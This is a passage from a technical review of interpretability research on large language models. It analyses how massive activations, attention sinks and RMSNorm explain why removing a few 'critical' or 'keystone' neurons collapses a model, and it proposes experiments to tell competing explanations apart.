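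The accuracy column suggests that losing the massive activations took away more than the ability to write an answer, which the benchmarks of Qin and colleagues and Ji and colleagues don't show. Three of the five question sets offer two options and two offer four, so guessing would give about 40 percent. The damaged models score close to that. Scores near 40 percent instead of zero suggest that the researchers compared the probabilities of the options and didn't require a written reply. If so, the models did little better than guessing even when they didn't have to write anything.

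### How one layer writes the spike

The numbers appear suddenly. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) followed them through several Llama and Qwen models, counting each attention or feed-forward block separately. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks (the second layer's feed-forward block) writes them. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels, so the numbers stay almost unchanged in the residual stream until block 62 cancels them by writing nearly the same numbers with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, they appear at block 14 of 72, and blocks 70 and 72 remove them.

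A feed-forward block can produce such large numbers because it multiplies two projections of the same input. For a large positive gate value, SiLU changes almost nothing, so hidden unit *i* is roughly

$$h_i \approx (g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

where *x* is the normalised input and *g*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the unit's rows in the gate and up-projections. In the units responsible for the spike, these two rows point in nearly the same direction, so the product is close to a square. An unusually large weight in the down-projection then multiplies the result. With a gate value of 20, an up value of 20 and a weight of 2, for example, one hidden unit would contribute 800 to its channel. Summed over all hidden units, the output in a spike channel *k* is approximately

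$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

The direction *s* is almost the same for every spike channel, and only the multiplier λₖ differs, so the channels spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. Most tokens have almost no component along *s*, so they don't produce spikes.

The first token almost always produces a spike because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Each attention head gives it a weight of one on itself, so the attention block becomes a fixed linear map for that token, and the early layers push almost any first token towards *s*. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each item in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary in first position, 127,956 of 128,256 produced a spike. Full stops and line breaks can also spike because they attend heavily to themselves in the early layers, so attention affects them in a similar way.

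Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to a single channel of the input to this feed-forward block. When that channel's value is large enough (or small enough, depending on the model), the block's output reduces to a mixture of a few columns of the down-projection. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the origin to one layer and reports that the direction of the resulting vector stays stable after that layer.

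So the spike passes through a very narrow part of the network. Each column of the down-projection belongs to one hidden unit, and each spike channel is one of its outputs. Masking a few of these hidden units or output channels could remove the spike. This is consistent with Qin and colleagues' finding that most critical neurons are in down-projections.

Yu and colleagues, whom Qin and colleagues cite, found "super weights", single weights whose removal severely damages a model, in down-projections. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) also uses down-projection coordinates to identify them. The large weights that Sun, Canziani and colleagues found behind the spike match the earlier description of super weights. Qin and colleagues object that removing a super weight only lowers accuracy, whereas removing their neurons destroys all language ability. We would expect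 this difference if both act on the spike, because a single weight makes one contribution to one channel, while masking several neurons can remove all the contributions to all the spike's channels.

Qin and colleagues also attribute the down-projection's importance to the bottleneck it creates by compressing a wide vector into a narrower one. This explanation is less convincing. Every layer has a down-projection of the same shape, so compression alone can't explain why three or four of its outputs matter so much more than the thousands of others. They mention a possible connection with attention sinks but leave it to future research.

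### What RMSNorm does with the spike

Before each block reads a token's vector, RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. Take a vector of 4,096 channels, with 4,095 of them at 1 and one at 1,000. Its root-mean-square size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4{,}095 \times 1^2 + 1{,}000^2}{4{,}096}} \approx 15.7$$

After the division, the spike is about 63.9 and every other channel is about 0.064. The spike can't get much larger, since no entry of a normalised vector can exceed the square root of 4,096, which is 64. If a researcher deletes the spike, the root-mean-square size falls to almost exactly 1, and every other channel becomes about 16 times larger. If the researcher reverses the spike's sign instead, its square stays the same, so the other channels don't change.

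Tokens differ from one another in their ordinary channels. Once RMSNorm has shrunk these channels to 0.064, the next block receives nearly the same input from every token with a spike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the vectors of different spike tokens in Llama 2 7B. The vectors varied before the spike appeared, but afterwards their cosine similarities were close to 1, meaning that they pointed in nearly the same direction.

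A near-constant vector produces a near-constant key. In each attention head, the spike tokens' keys lie in only one or two dimensions out of the full head size. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to that fixed key than to the keys of other tokens. In those heads, the first token gets the highest score for almost any text and becomes an attention sink. Its value vector is also nearly constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues separated the sink tokens' contribution to the attention output from the rest and found that it was almost identical for every token in the text.

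The order in which the spike and the sink appear fits this chain. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared three model families and found that the spike appears two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama.

Deleting the spike would reverse each step. The first token's ordinary channels would grow, its key would depend on which word it is, and queries would no longer match it reliably. If a head had put 95 percent of its attention weight on the sink and 5 percent on the rest of the text, all of the weight would now go to the rest, and the head would write about 20 times as much of that text's content into the residual stream. The same would happen in many heads, in nearly every layer and at every later token, so an error in a few numbers at one token could ruin a whole text.

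### Halving, reversing and deleting the neurons

The critical neurons of Qin and colleagues provide a rough test of this account, because the researchers scaled them by several factors in two 70-billion-parameter models and measured perplexity on WikiText-103. If the neurons write the spike, scaling them should scale the spike. The middle columns apply the same factors to the spike in the worked example:

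| Factor | Spike after RMSNorm | Other channels after RMSNorm | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct perplexity | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.0 | 0.013 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 63.9 | 0.064 | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 63.8 | 0.080 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 63.5 | 0.127 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 62.6 | 0.209 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 3,850,000 | 21,948 |
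| −1 | −63.9 | 0.064 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | −64.0 | 0.013 | 189 | 401 |

The example explains several of these results. Halving a spike of 1,000 still leaves it far larger than the other values in the vector, so the normalised vector hardly changes and the model should keep working. Deleting the spike changes the normalised vector completely. Reversing its sign leaves the other channels small, which would explain why this does so much less damage than deletion. Making the spike five times larger should be nearly harmless, as it was in the DeepSeek model.

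It fails badly at 0.3. In the example, a spike of 300 dominates the vector almost as completely as one of 500, yet both models collapse somewhere between factors of 0.3 and 0.5. The real spike might be smaller relative to the other channels, but that would only move the change to a different point, and the change would still be gradual.

Attention could make a gradual change abrupt. If a sink competes with 1,000 other tokens that all have the same score, softmax gives it 96 percent of the attention when its score is 10 higher than theirs, but only 13 percent when its score is 5 higher. A modest change in the first token's key could therefore take away most of the sink's attention. The squaring step in the feed-forward block might also contribute. Some models build the spike in two stages (Qwen2.5 7B uses blocks 8 and 10), so weakening the first stage could weaken the second stage's output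 disproportionately. Both ideas are guesses, but the first is easy to check by measuring how much attention the first token receives as the factor goes from 0.5 to 0.3.

The example also doesn't fit the effect of multiplying the neurons by five, which raised perplexity to 1,296 in the Llama model when the example predicts hardly any change. Reversing the neurons and multiplying them by five did less damage than multiplying alone in the Llama model, but far more in the DeepSeek model. One possible reason is that the seven critical neurons in the Llama model don't all have the same function.

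Reversing the sign of the spikes does much less damage than deleting them, although the DeepSeek model's perplexity still rises sixteenfold. This is harder to explain than the example suggests. A spike's sign doesn't affect how RMSNorm scales the other channels, but it does affect the key projection. If every spike channel changes sign, the first token's key points the opposite way, and a head that gave this token its highest score should now give it one of its lowest. The sink would be gone, which should be almost as bad as deleting the spikes. One possible explanation is that growth in the first token's ordinary channels harms the model more than the loss of attention to that token. Another is that the scaled neurons may write only some of the spike channels, and the rest keep the key pointing in roughly the same direction.

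Qin and colleagues reported that the "RMSNorm value" was unchanged, but that value probably isn't the size of any token's vector, so the result doesn't count against the spike explanation.

### Backups that cover single losses

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct keeps its perplexity below 25 when any three of its four critical neurons are gone, but not when all four are. RMSNorm could produce this pattern without any special backup circuit. Suppose that a vector of 4,096 channels contains four spikes of 1,000 and that all its other entries are 1:

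| Spikes deleted | Root-mean-square size | Other channels after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 0.032 |
| One | 27.1 | 0.037 |
| Two | 22.1 | 0.045 |
| Three | 15.7 | 0.064 |
| All four | 1.0 | 1.000 |

Each of the first three deletions has a small effect, slightly larger each time, but the fourth makes the ordinary channels about 16 times larger. The measured perplexities follow the same pattern, rising slightly when one or two neurons are removed, more clearly with three, and enormously with four. The comparison is only suggestive, because Qin and colleagues don't report whether their four neurons write four different spikes.

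The surviving spike would also have to give the first token a usable key. Reducing four equal spikes to one turns the normalised vector by 60 degrees. The key may still be usable, because the keys of spike tokens have been found to occupy only one or two dimensions in each head. If the key projection maps the different spike channels to almost the same direction, any one of them can produce nearly the same key.

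A trained network can also compensate more actively, through what is called self-repair. When researchers remove one part, later parts receive different inputs, and their outputs may change in ways that offset some of the loss. The partial compensation that Qin and colleagues suggest would be an example. Self-repair can hide the loss of one part as long as another can still do its work. It can't help when researchers remove a part together with all its substitutes, or when later parts need the missing signal to respond at all.

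To distinguish self-repair from the effect of RMSNorm, researchers could mask three of the four neurons and inspect the first token's vector right after the layer that writes the spike. If the remaining spike has its usual size and the ordinary channels are still small, RMSNorm is enough to explain why the model still works. If another part of the network has raised its output to replace the missing spikes, that would be self-repair.

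In either case, removing neurons one at a time is a poor way to find the ones a model depends on, because all four would rank far down the list.

### Models that don't need the spike

A model can perform well without massive activations if it never learns to use them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. This gave each head a permanent place to put unneeded attention. The model performed as well as the standard version without developing massive activations. Adding an ordinary sink token at the start of the text didn't prevent them.

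*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* reports a related experiment with two 160-million-parameter models, one of which was trained with a dedicated sink token in every sample. The two models had similar training curves. On long texts, the model with the sink token needed only that token to stay stable, while the ordinary model needed several opening tokens.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran tests on a larger scale. They trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design each time. The sink ratio in their results measures how common attention sinks are:

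| Change to the design | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| An element-by-element function in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| No weight decay in training | 10.4 | 33.8 | 12,275 |

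Changing the normalisation removed most of the spike but left perplexity and attention sinks intact, so neither sinks nor good language modelling requires a large spike. The last row shows that a bigger spike doesn't produce more sinks. This agrees with the worked example, where enlarging a spike that already dominates the vector has almost no effect.

They also tested gated attention, in which the model computes a multiplier for the output of its attention heads. When the multiplier depended on the current token's hidden state, spikes practically disappeared and sinks became much rarer, with little effect on perplexity. A separate gate for each head or channel eliminated sinks entirely. Gates that depended only on position or on the identity of the token left strong sinks in place. Gates that respond to the hidden state probably reduce sinks because they let a head turn down its own output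 instead of attending to a harmless token.

Extra normalisation does not always prevent spikes, though. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma-3's activations exceeded the range of 16-bit numbers and became infinite. Earlier investigators had traced this to successive normalisation steps, in which the one applied to the output produced excessively large values. RMSNorm multiplies each normalised channel by a learned scale factor, and a large factor can create a new spike.

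These results are consistent with the collapse in existing models. When a model is trained with the spike, its later layers come to depend on it, even if the model could have been trained without it. If the spike explanation is right, the search used by Qin and colleagues should need to remove many more neurons to break a model with gated attention, or should fail to break it at all. If removing three or four neurons were still enough, their importance would have to come from something other than the spike.

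The evidence is thinner for mixture-of-experts models. Mixtral-8x7B has massive activations in two fixed channels, like the ordinary models, but the two Llama models were the only language models in which Sun, Chen and colleagues compared setting such activations to zero with setting them to their mean. A spike might depend on very few neurons in Mixtral too. First tokens have similar internal representations once they carry a spike, so later layers probably send them to the same experts. The keystone counts don't clearly support a dependence on so few neurons, since Ji and colleagues had to remove 151 neurons to collapse the base version of Mixtral and 6,400 to collapse the instruction-tuned one.

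### Steady signals at every token

Ji and colleagues instead conclude that keystone neurons are "high-throughput, low-noise pathways" through the network. They plotted neurons' mean activation against relative variation, normalising the values within each layer so that a few layers with large activations couldn't dominate the plot. The keystone neurons had high mean activation and low relative variation, while most other neurons either sat near the origin or varied a lot.

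The search guarantees strong activations because it selects neurons for them. The low variation from token to token is more informative, because a neuron that swings between large positive and large negative values would also have a high average magnitude. But a plot of activations can't show that later layers use a signal from these channels. A channel that always has the value 40 is strongly active but carries no information about the text.

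A keystone neuron's activation varies little relative to its mean, but the mean is so large that this variation could still carry a lot of information. For example, a neuron that averages 40 and varies by 10 percent has a standard deviation of 4. If a typical neuron's whole activation is around 1, the keystone neuron's variation is four times as large.

The best evidence that the variation matters is that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still collapsed when Ji and colleagues fixed the keystone neurons at typical values. The size of the disturbance can't easily account for this. Take keystone activations that are 40 times the typical size, the ratio at which size alone could explain the collapse under zeroing, and assume that they vary by 10 percent. Fixing 90 of them at their true means would then disturb the model about as much as zeroing

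$$90 \times (0.1 \times 40)^2 = 1{,}440$$

typical neurons. Yet removing 1,408 random neurons barely affected the same model's scores. For the disturbance to match the removal of 43,136 random neurons, which did leave the model practically useless, the activations would have to vary by about 55 percent, and the plot is supposed to show that they vary little. So either the variation carries something the model can't do without, or the constants were wrong in some important place.

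The first token is the obvious candidate for such a place. Ji and colleagues took their constants from generated tokens, where a spike channel has ordinary values. Suppose that a channel reaches 2,500 at the first token and stays near 1 everywhere else. Replacing its first-token value with its mean over the generated tokens, about 1, removes more than 99.9 percent of the spike. For this channel, using the "realistic" constant would be practically the same as zero ablation. Sun, Chen and colleagues found no damage because they used the mean of the spike itself.

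How to interpret the collapse depends on when the replacement started, which is unknown. A model normally processes the prompt once and stores its tokens' keys and values to reuse while generating. If the researchers replaced activations only after that point, the first token's stored keys and values still reflected the spike, and the collapse would be strong evidence for the steady-signal explanation. If they started earlier, the result fits both explanations.

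The way keystone neurons are selected gives some support to the steady-signal explanation. The search scores only generated tokens, so keystone neurons must be active well beyond the start of the prompt. In this they resemble "outlier features", which are channels of the residual stream that are large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none was in a channel with massive activations, so one model can have two separate kinds of large activation. A single neuron could still contribute to both the steady signal and the spike, with a moderate value at most tokens and a crucial contribution to the spike at the first token.

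Qwen3-8B is the strongest case against explaining every collapse by the loss of the spike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that 99.93 percent of its vocabulary triggers massive activations in first position. When Ji and colleagues removed its keystone neurons, the model could no longer answer any benchmark question, but its perplexity barely rose. In both Llama 2 models, losing the spike pushed perplexity into the thousands or beyond. If Qwen3-8B depends on its spike in a similar way, the spike must have survived the removal, and something else must have ruined the answers. Confirming that dependence would require running the zero-and-mean comparison on Qwen3-8B.

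### Restoring the spike

A direct test would remove the neurons and put the spike back. Researchers would first run the intact model and record its massive activations at the first token and at any other token that carries them. They would then mask the neurons at every token as usual, but write the recorded values into the residual stream just after the layer where the spike normally appears. Two further runs would mask the neurons only at the spike tokens, and only at all the other tokens. The explanations make opposite predictions:

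| Experiment | Spike explanation | Steady-signal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mask at every token, then restore the spike | The model recovers | The model stays broken |
| Mask only at spike tokens | The model collapses | The model is mostly unharmed |
| Mask only at all other tokens | The model is mostly unharmed | The model collapses |

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* contains an experiment that comes close. Between all the blocks of Llama-3-8B, it sets the three residual stream channels where the massive activations occur (788, 1384 and 4062) to zero or to each layer's median. It then compares the effect on attention and on the model's loss with that of fixing three random channels. But the experiment tests only the spike and doesn't involve critical or keystone neurons. Using the median also wouldn't preserve the spike if the researchers took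 it over all tokens, because nearly all tokens have ordinary values in those channels.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct would be a good model for the full test because removing either its four critical neurons or its 42 keystone neurons has already been shown to collapse it. Researchers should run the three experiments on each set separately and record both perplexity and accuracy. On present evidence, restoring the spike will most likely rescue the model from the loss of its critical neurons. The result for the keystone neurons is much harder to predict. If perplexity recovers but the model still can't answer questions, these neurons probably help to write the spike and also carry a signal the model needs to answer.

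## Where do these neurons sit, when do they form, and do the studies find the same ones?

In all six models that appear in both main studies, the keystone set is at least ten times as large as the critical set from the noise search:

| Model | Keystone neurons | Share of all neurons (%) | Neurons from the noise search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 69 | 0.024 | 3 | 23 |
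| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 42 | 0.012 | 4 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 563 | 0.094 | 23 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,077 | 0.083 | 10 | 108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,090 | 0.162 | 3 | 697 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 126 | 0.010 | 3 | 42 |

The shares are calculated from the models' published dimensions, using the keystone study's way of counting. Ji and colleagues report different shares for two of these models. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct they give 0.0034 percent, apparently because they divided by the total for the 8-billion-parameter model.

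Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B have identical dimensions, but the keystone set is almost twice as large in the DeepSeek model as in the Qwen model, while the set from the noise search is less than a third as large. That would be odd if both searches found the same neurons and differed only in how many harmless ones they also picked up.

Neither team reports whether its sets contain any of the other's neurons. The usual measure of overlap, shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, would be tiny regardless because the sets differ so much in size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it couldn't exceed 3/2,090, or 0.14 percent. Checking whether the large set contains the small one would be more useful.

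Whether the studies find the same neurons may have no literal answer, because the teams seem to count different things in the down-projection. The keystone study seems to count its inputs, the hidden units. Lu and colleagues count its outputs, and Qin and colleagues appear to do the same. If so, no output could be on the keystone list, however important it was. To compare the sets, researchers would have to trace each critical output back to the hidden units that contribute most to it, then check whether those units are among the keystone neurons.

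### Two scores, two sets

No published study seems to have made this comparison, but Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, made a related one. They scored every hidden unit in the feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.1-8B by

$$\mathrm{LP}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u_i\, s_i)^2\big]$$

where *u*ᵢ is the unit's activation and *s*ᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the unit were zero. They call the top 1 percent in each layer (144 of 14,336 units) "supernodes". In a typical layer, these account for 58.7 percent of the total score.

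The supernodes overlap only weakly with the 1 percent of units that have the strongest activations. So two reasonable scores can select mostly different neurons from the same layer of a model. A low overlap between the keystone and critical sets therefore wouldn't prove that the two sets have different functions.

Which units count as supernodes also depends on the text used to rank them. When Cherilyn and Safaai repeated the ranking on Wikipedia articles, web pages, code and scientific papers, the sets overlapped by about 6 percent on average. Two sets of 144 with that overlap share about 16 units, whereas random sets would share one or two. Sets chosen by activation were more stable, which fits the high stability of the keystone sets.

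Their results may also help explain why ranking by activation worked for Ji and colleagues but failed for Qin and colleagues, who tried it only on models with 70 billion parameters or more. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the top 1 percent of units held 27.0 percent of the total squared activation and 40.2 percent of the total loss score. By the same measures, the share of activation fell to 21.1 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model, while the share of the loss score rose to 61.4 percent. Activation alone may therefore be a poorer guide in larger models. However, the loss score, like any score based on gradients, can miss neurons that are harmless to weaken but disastrous to remove.

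### Layers 1 and 30

Qin and colleagues found most of their critical neurons in the down-projections of the first and last few layers. They suggest that early layers extract basic features, late layers assemble the output, and middle layers have enough redundancy to tolerate damage. This is plausible but too general to explain why a few channels in the early and late layers matter so much more than their neighbours.

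LLaVA's language model has 32 layers, which Lu and colleagues number from zero. Three of the five critical gate neurons are in layer 1, and the other two are in layer 30. The four critical down-projection neurons are split evenly between the same two layers.

Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 7B, layer 1 (counting from zero) writes the massive activations and layer 30, the second-to-last, cancels them. The number of neurons also matches, since Llama 2 7B has massive activations in two channels and Lu and colleagues found two outputs in each layer. One pair would write the massive activations and the other would cancel them. If so, the critical outputs in both layers should be channels 1415 and 2533, which is easy to check.

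*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes a "super neuron" that may be one of the gate neurons. This neuron, hidden unit 7890 in layer 1, has a gate that opens strongly for the first token and hardly at all for later ones. Its largest down-projection weights send its output into a few residual channels, including 2533.

The idea that two neurons write the spike and two cancel it fits poorly with results from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. If only two of that model's four critical neurons wrote the spike, removing those two should have broken the model, but removing every pair Qin and colleagues tried did almost no harm. All four may help to write the spike in that model. In LLaVA, the two outputs in layer 30 may rank high because they produce enormous numbers, without contributing to the collapse. Removing only the two in layer 1 would show whether the layer 30 outputs contribute.

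*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) confirms that massive activations need the residual stream to spread from early layers to the rest of the network. In networks without residual connections, they still appeared in early layers but mostly failed to reach later ones.

### An even spread that the search partly creates

Keystone neurons are much less concentrated. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ji and colleagues found them in all six types of matrix they searched. The Qwen2.5 models have slightly more of them in layers near the input and output than in the middle layers. In the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, they are spread fairly evenly across layers.

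Much of this evenness comes from the method. The keystone search ranks each matrix in each layer separately, so every layer starts with about the same number of candidates for each prompt. The profile becomes uneven mainly where the four prompts agree more in some layers than in others. The noise search ranks the whole model in one list, so a few layers with very large activations can fill the top places. The two searches could therefore produce an even profile and a clustered one from the same network.

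The slight U shape in Qwen2.5 is more informative than the flat profiles because the search wouldn't produce it by default. For the smallest sets, a profile's shape means very little. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has only 30 keystone neurons across 32 layers.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions. Ji and colleagues conclude that keystone neurons form mostly during pretraining and that later training mainly "thickens the same backbone". They compared the keystone neurons in several pretrained models with those in the instruction-tuned versions, and report high overlap for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models but substantially lower overlap for Gemma 3.

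The set sizes limit how large these overlaps can be. The last column shows the overlap if the larger set contained the whole of the smaller one:

| Model | Keystone neurons, pretrained | Keystone neurons, instruction-tuned | Largest possible overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22 | 42 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 90 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57 | 69 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 966 | 1,077 | 90 |
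| Gemma-3-1B | 218 | 96 | 44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 151 | 6,400 | 2 |

By this measure, which Ji and colleagues used to compare prompts, at most a third of the neurons in the two Llama-3.1-8B sets could be shared. A high overlap for that model would have to be measured differently, for example as the share of the pretrained set that survives.

Gemma's set shrinks rather than thickens, from 218 neurons to 96. At least 122 of the original neurons therefore drop out, and the low overlap means that many of the 96 are new. Mixtral, which Ji and colleagues leave out of their comparison, is even harder to reconcile with the claim that the backbone stays the same. At least 6,249 of the 6,400 neurons in its instruction-tuned version, or 98 percent, were not in the pretrained set.

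The Qwen3 pair probably doesn't test the claim, because both models seem to have been trained further after pretraining. Ji and colleagues treat Qwen3-30B-A3B as the pretrained model, but Alibaba releases the pretrained version under a name ending in "Base". The model they used scores 94.6 percent on competition mathematics, which suggests that it had already been through extensive further training.

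The growing sets may have a simpler explanation. An instruction-tuned model may just tolerate more damage before every score reaches zero, because it has had more training in giving answers in the required form. The neurons could then have the same ranking in both versions, with a later stopping point in the tuned one. Comparing the top 151 neurons in both versions of Mixtral would show whether training changed which neurons were important or only how many the model could lose.

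### The same neurons in related models

Qin and colleagues ran a more direct test of inheritance. They took the seven critical neurons from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the three from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and masked neurons with the same layer and index in related models. These are the perplexities on 1,000 samples from WikiText-103:

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
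|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (source) | 7 | 5.54 | 3,850,230 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7 | 4.25 | 21,410,523 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7 | 4.35 | 33,289,073 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (source) | 3 | 6.48 | 22,315 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 5.50 | 51,351 |

All three related models collapsed, and their perplexity rose more than in the models where the search had found the neurons. This is strong evidence that these neurons were already critical after pretraining and that instruction tuning didn't create the dependence.

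Qin and colleagues go further and call the dependence one of the models' "fundamental architectural properties", but the test doesn't support that. Matching positions suggest shared weights, because the numbering of the residual channels is arbitrary. One could shuffle the channels, rearrange all the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So there is no reason to expect two models with the same architecture but different random starting weights to have a spike in the same channel.

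Sun, Chen and colleagues used the same reasoning when they found massive activations in channel 2070 of both Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and suggested that Mixtral's developers may have started from Mistral's weights. The transfer result likewise suggests that Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have some training in common. To find out what the architecture contributes, researchers would need to train the same design several times from different starting weights and run the search on each resulting model.

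Even if a set of neurons breaks a related model, a new search of that model might find a different set. The search found seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and three in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek trained from it. Qin and colleagues don't report whether the three are among the seven. If they are, masking only those three in the parent model would show whether the other four are needed to make it collapse.

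### Outlier channels appear before the model needs them

Nobody seems to have run either search on a series of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. But several studies have tracked related signals across checkpoints.

In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked massive activations in Pythia, a family of nine models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published 154 checkpoints for each model, covering 143,000 training steps. The researchers divided the largest activation in every layer by the median at each checkpoint they examined. The models had no massive activations at the start of training. By the end, the ratio had reached 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest.

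The timing depended on depth. In the first and last few layers, the ratio peaked within about 60,000 steps and then declined. In the middle layers, it was usually still rising when training ended. The researchers fitted both patterns with a single formula:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda x_t}\log(x_t) + K, \qquad x_t = \gamma t + t_0$$

Here *t* is the training step, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each layer. When λ is near zero, the curve keeps rising slowly, while a larger λ makes it peak and then decline. The curve accounts for 98 percent of the variation on average, but it has five free constants per layer, so the close fit doesn't explain why the growth happens.

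The spike is usually in the middle layers, so their rising curves suggest that it keeps growing throughout training. The decline in the other layers is harder to interpret, because the ratio also falls if the median rises.

*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) followed "outlier dimensions", channels with extreme activations on most inputs, in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The researchers also removed the channels at each checkpoint and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly:

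| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Also in the final set | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy, outliers removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4 | 26.5 |

Far more channels became extreme from step 3,000, about 2 percent of the way through training. Removing them began to reduce accuracy only at that point, and the effect was small at first. The channels therefore became extreme before the model depended on them, so checkpoint studies that measure only activation size may date the dependence too early.

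Cherilyn and Safaai similarly found that their loss score became more concentrated in a few units over ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. This agrees with Ji and colleagues' conclusion that the dependence comes mainly from pretraining, although none of these studies tracked keystone neurons.

Neuron rankings may be less stable in mixture-of-experts models. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked the neurons inside each expert at successive checkpoints. The correlation between the first and last rankings was only 0.337 in OLMoE and 0.450 in OpenMoE. The rankings changed even when the distribution of tokens among the experts hardly did. A correlation across all neurons is weak evidence about the top few, but this instability might partly explain why the two versions of Mixtral have such different keystone sets.

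### One phenomenon or two?

The critical neurons of Qin and colleagues and the LLaVA neurons of Lu and colleagues probably belong to the same phenomenon as massive activations and super weights. They occur in the same layers and the same matrix, and they stay the same when the input changes. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports comparable stability in OLMo-1B, where nine weight positions in the down-projections produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples. The next most consistent position did so in only 63 percent of them. One would expect such a small, fixed set, clearly separated from the rest, if a few channels write a nearly constant spike.

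The keystone sets are less clearly bounded. They are larger, they change somewhat with the prompt, and in Mixtral and Gemma they change greatly between versions of the model. They may still contain the hidden units that write the spike, along with many others that are active at every token. The literature probably describes two phenomena that share some neurons, but the evidence for the second is much weaker because nobody has separated it from the first.

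Researchers could test this in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by identifying the hidden units that contribute most to the spike, then removing only the keystone neurons, out of 42, that are not among them. If the model still scored zero on every benchmark, those neurons would be critical for a reason other than the spike. If it answered normally, the keystone search would mostly have found the neurons behind the spike again, along with some strongly active neurons that the model can do without.

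## How do they differ from neurons tied to one task or language?

Many ablation studies report that removing certain neurons damages one ability and leaves the others nearly intact, rather than collapsing the whole model. Ji and colleagues cite such studies on languages, programming and arithmetic. Song, He and colleagues (2024) were among the first to ask whether tasks in general have their own neurons. In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, they located neurons for eight tasks and tested them by suppressing and amplifying them.

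Both kinds of result can be true of the same model because the searches select different neurons, and sometimes the researchers also do different things to them.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of specialised neurons. The researchers gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks test language, 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine test physical reasoning and nine test social reasoning. Neuroscientists have linked each domain to a separate network in the human brain.

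Each task consists of pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the right answer. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers looked only at the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. At the last token of the prompt, they gave unit *i* the score

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

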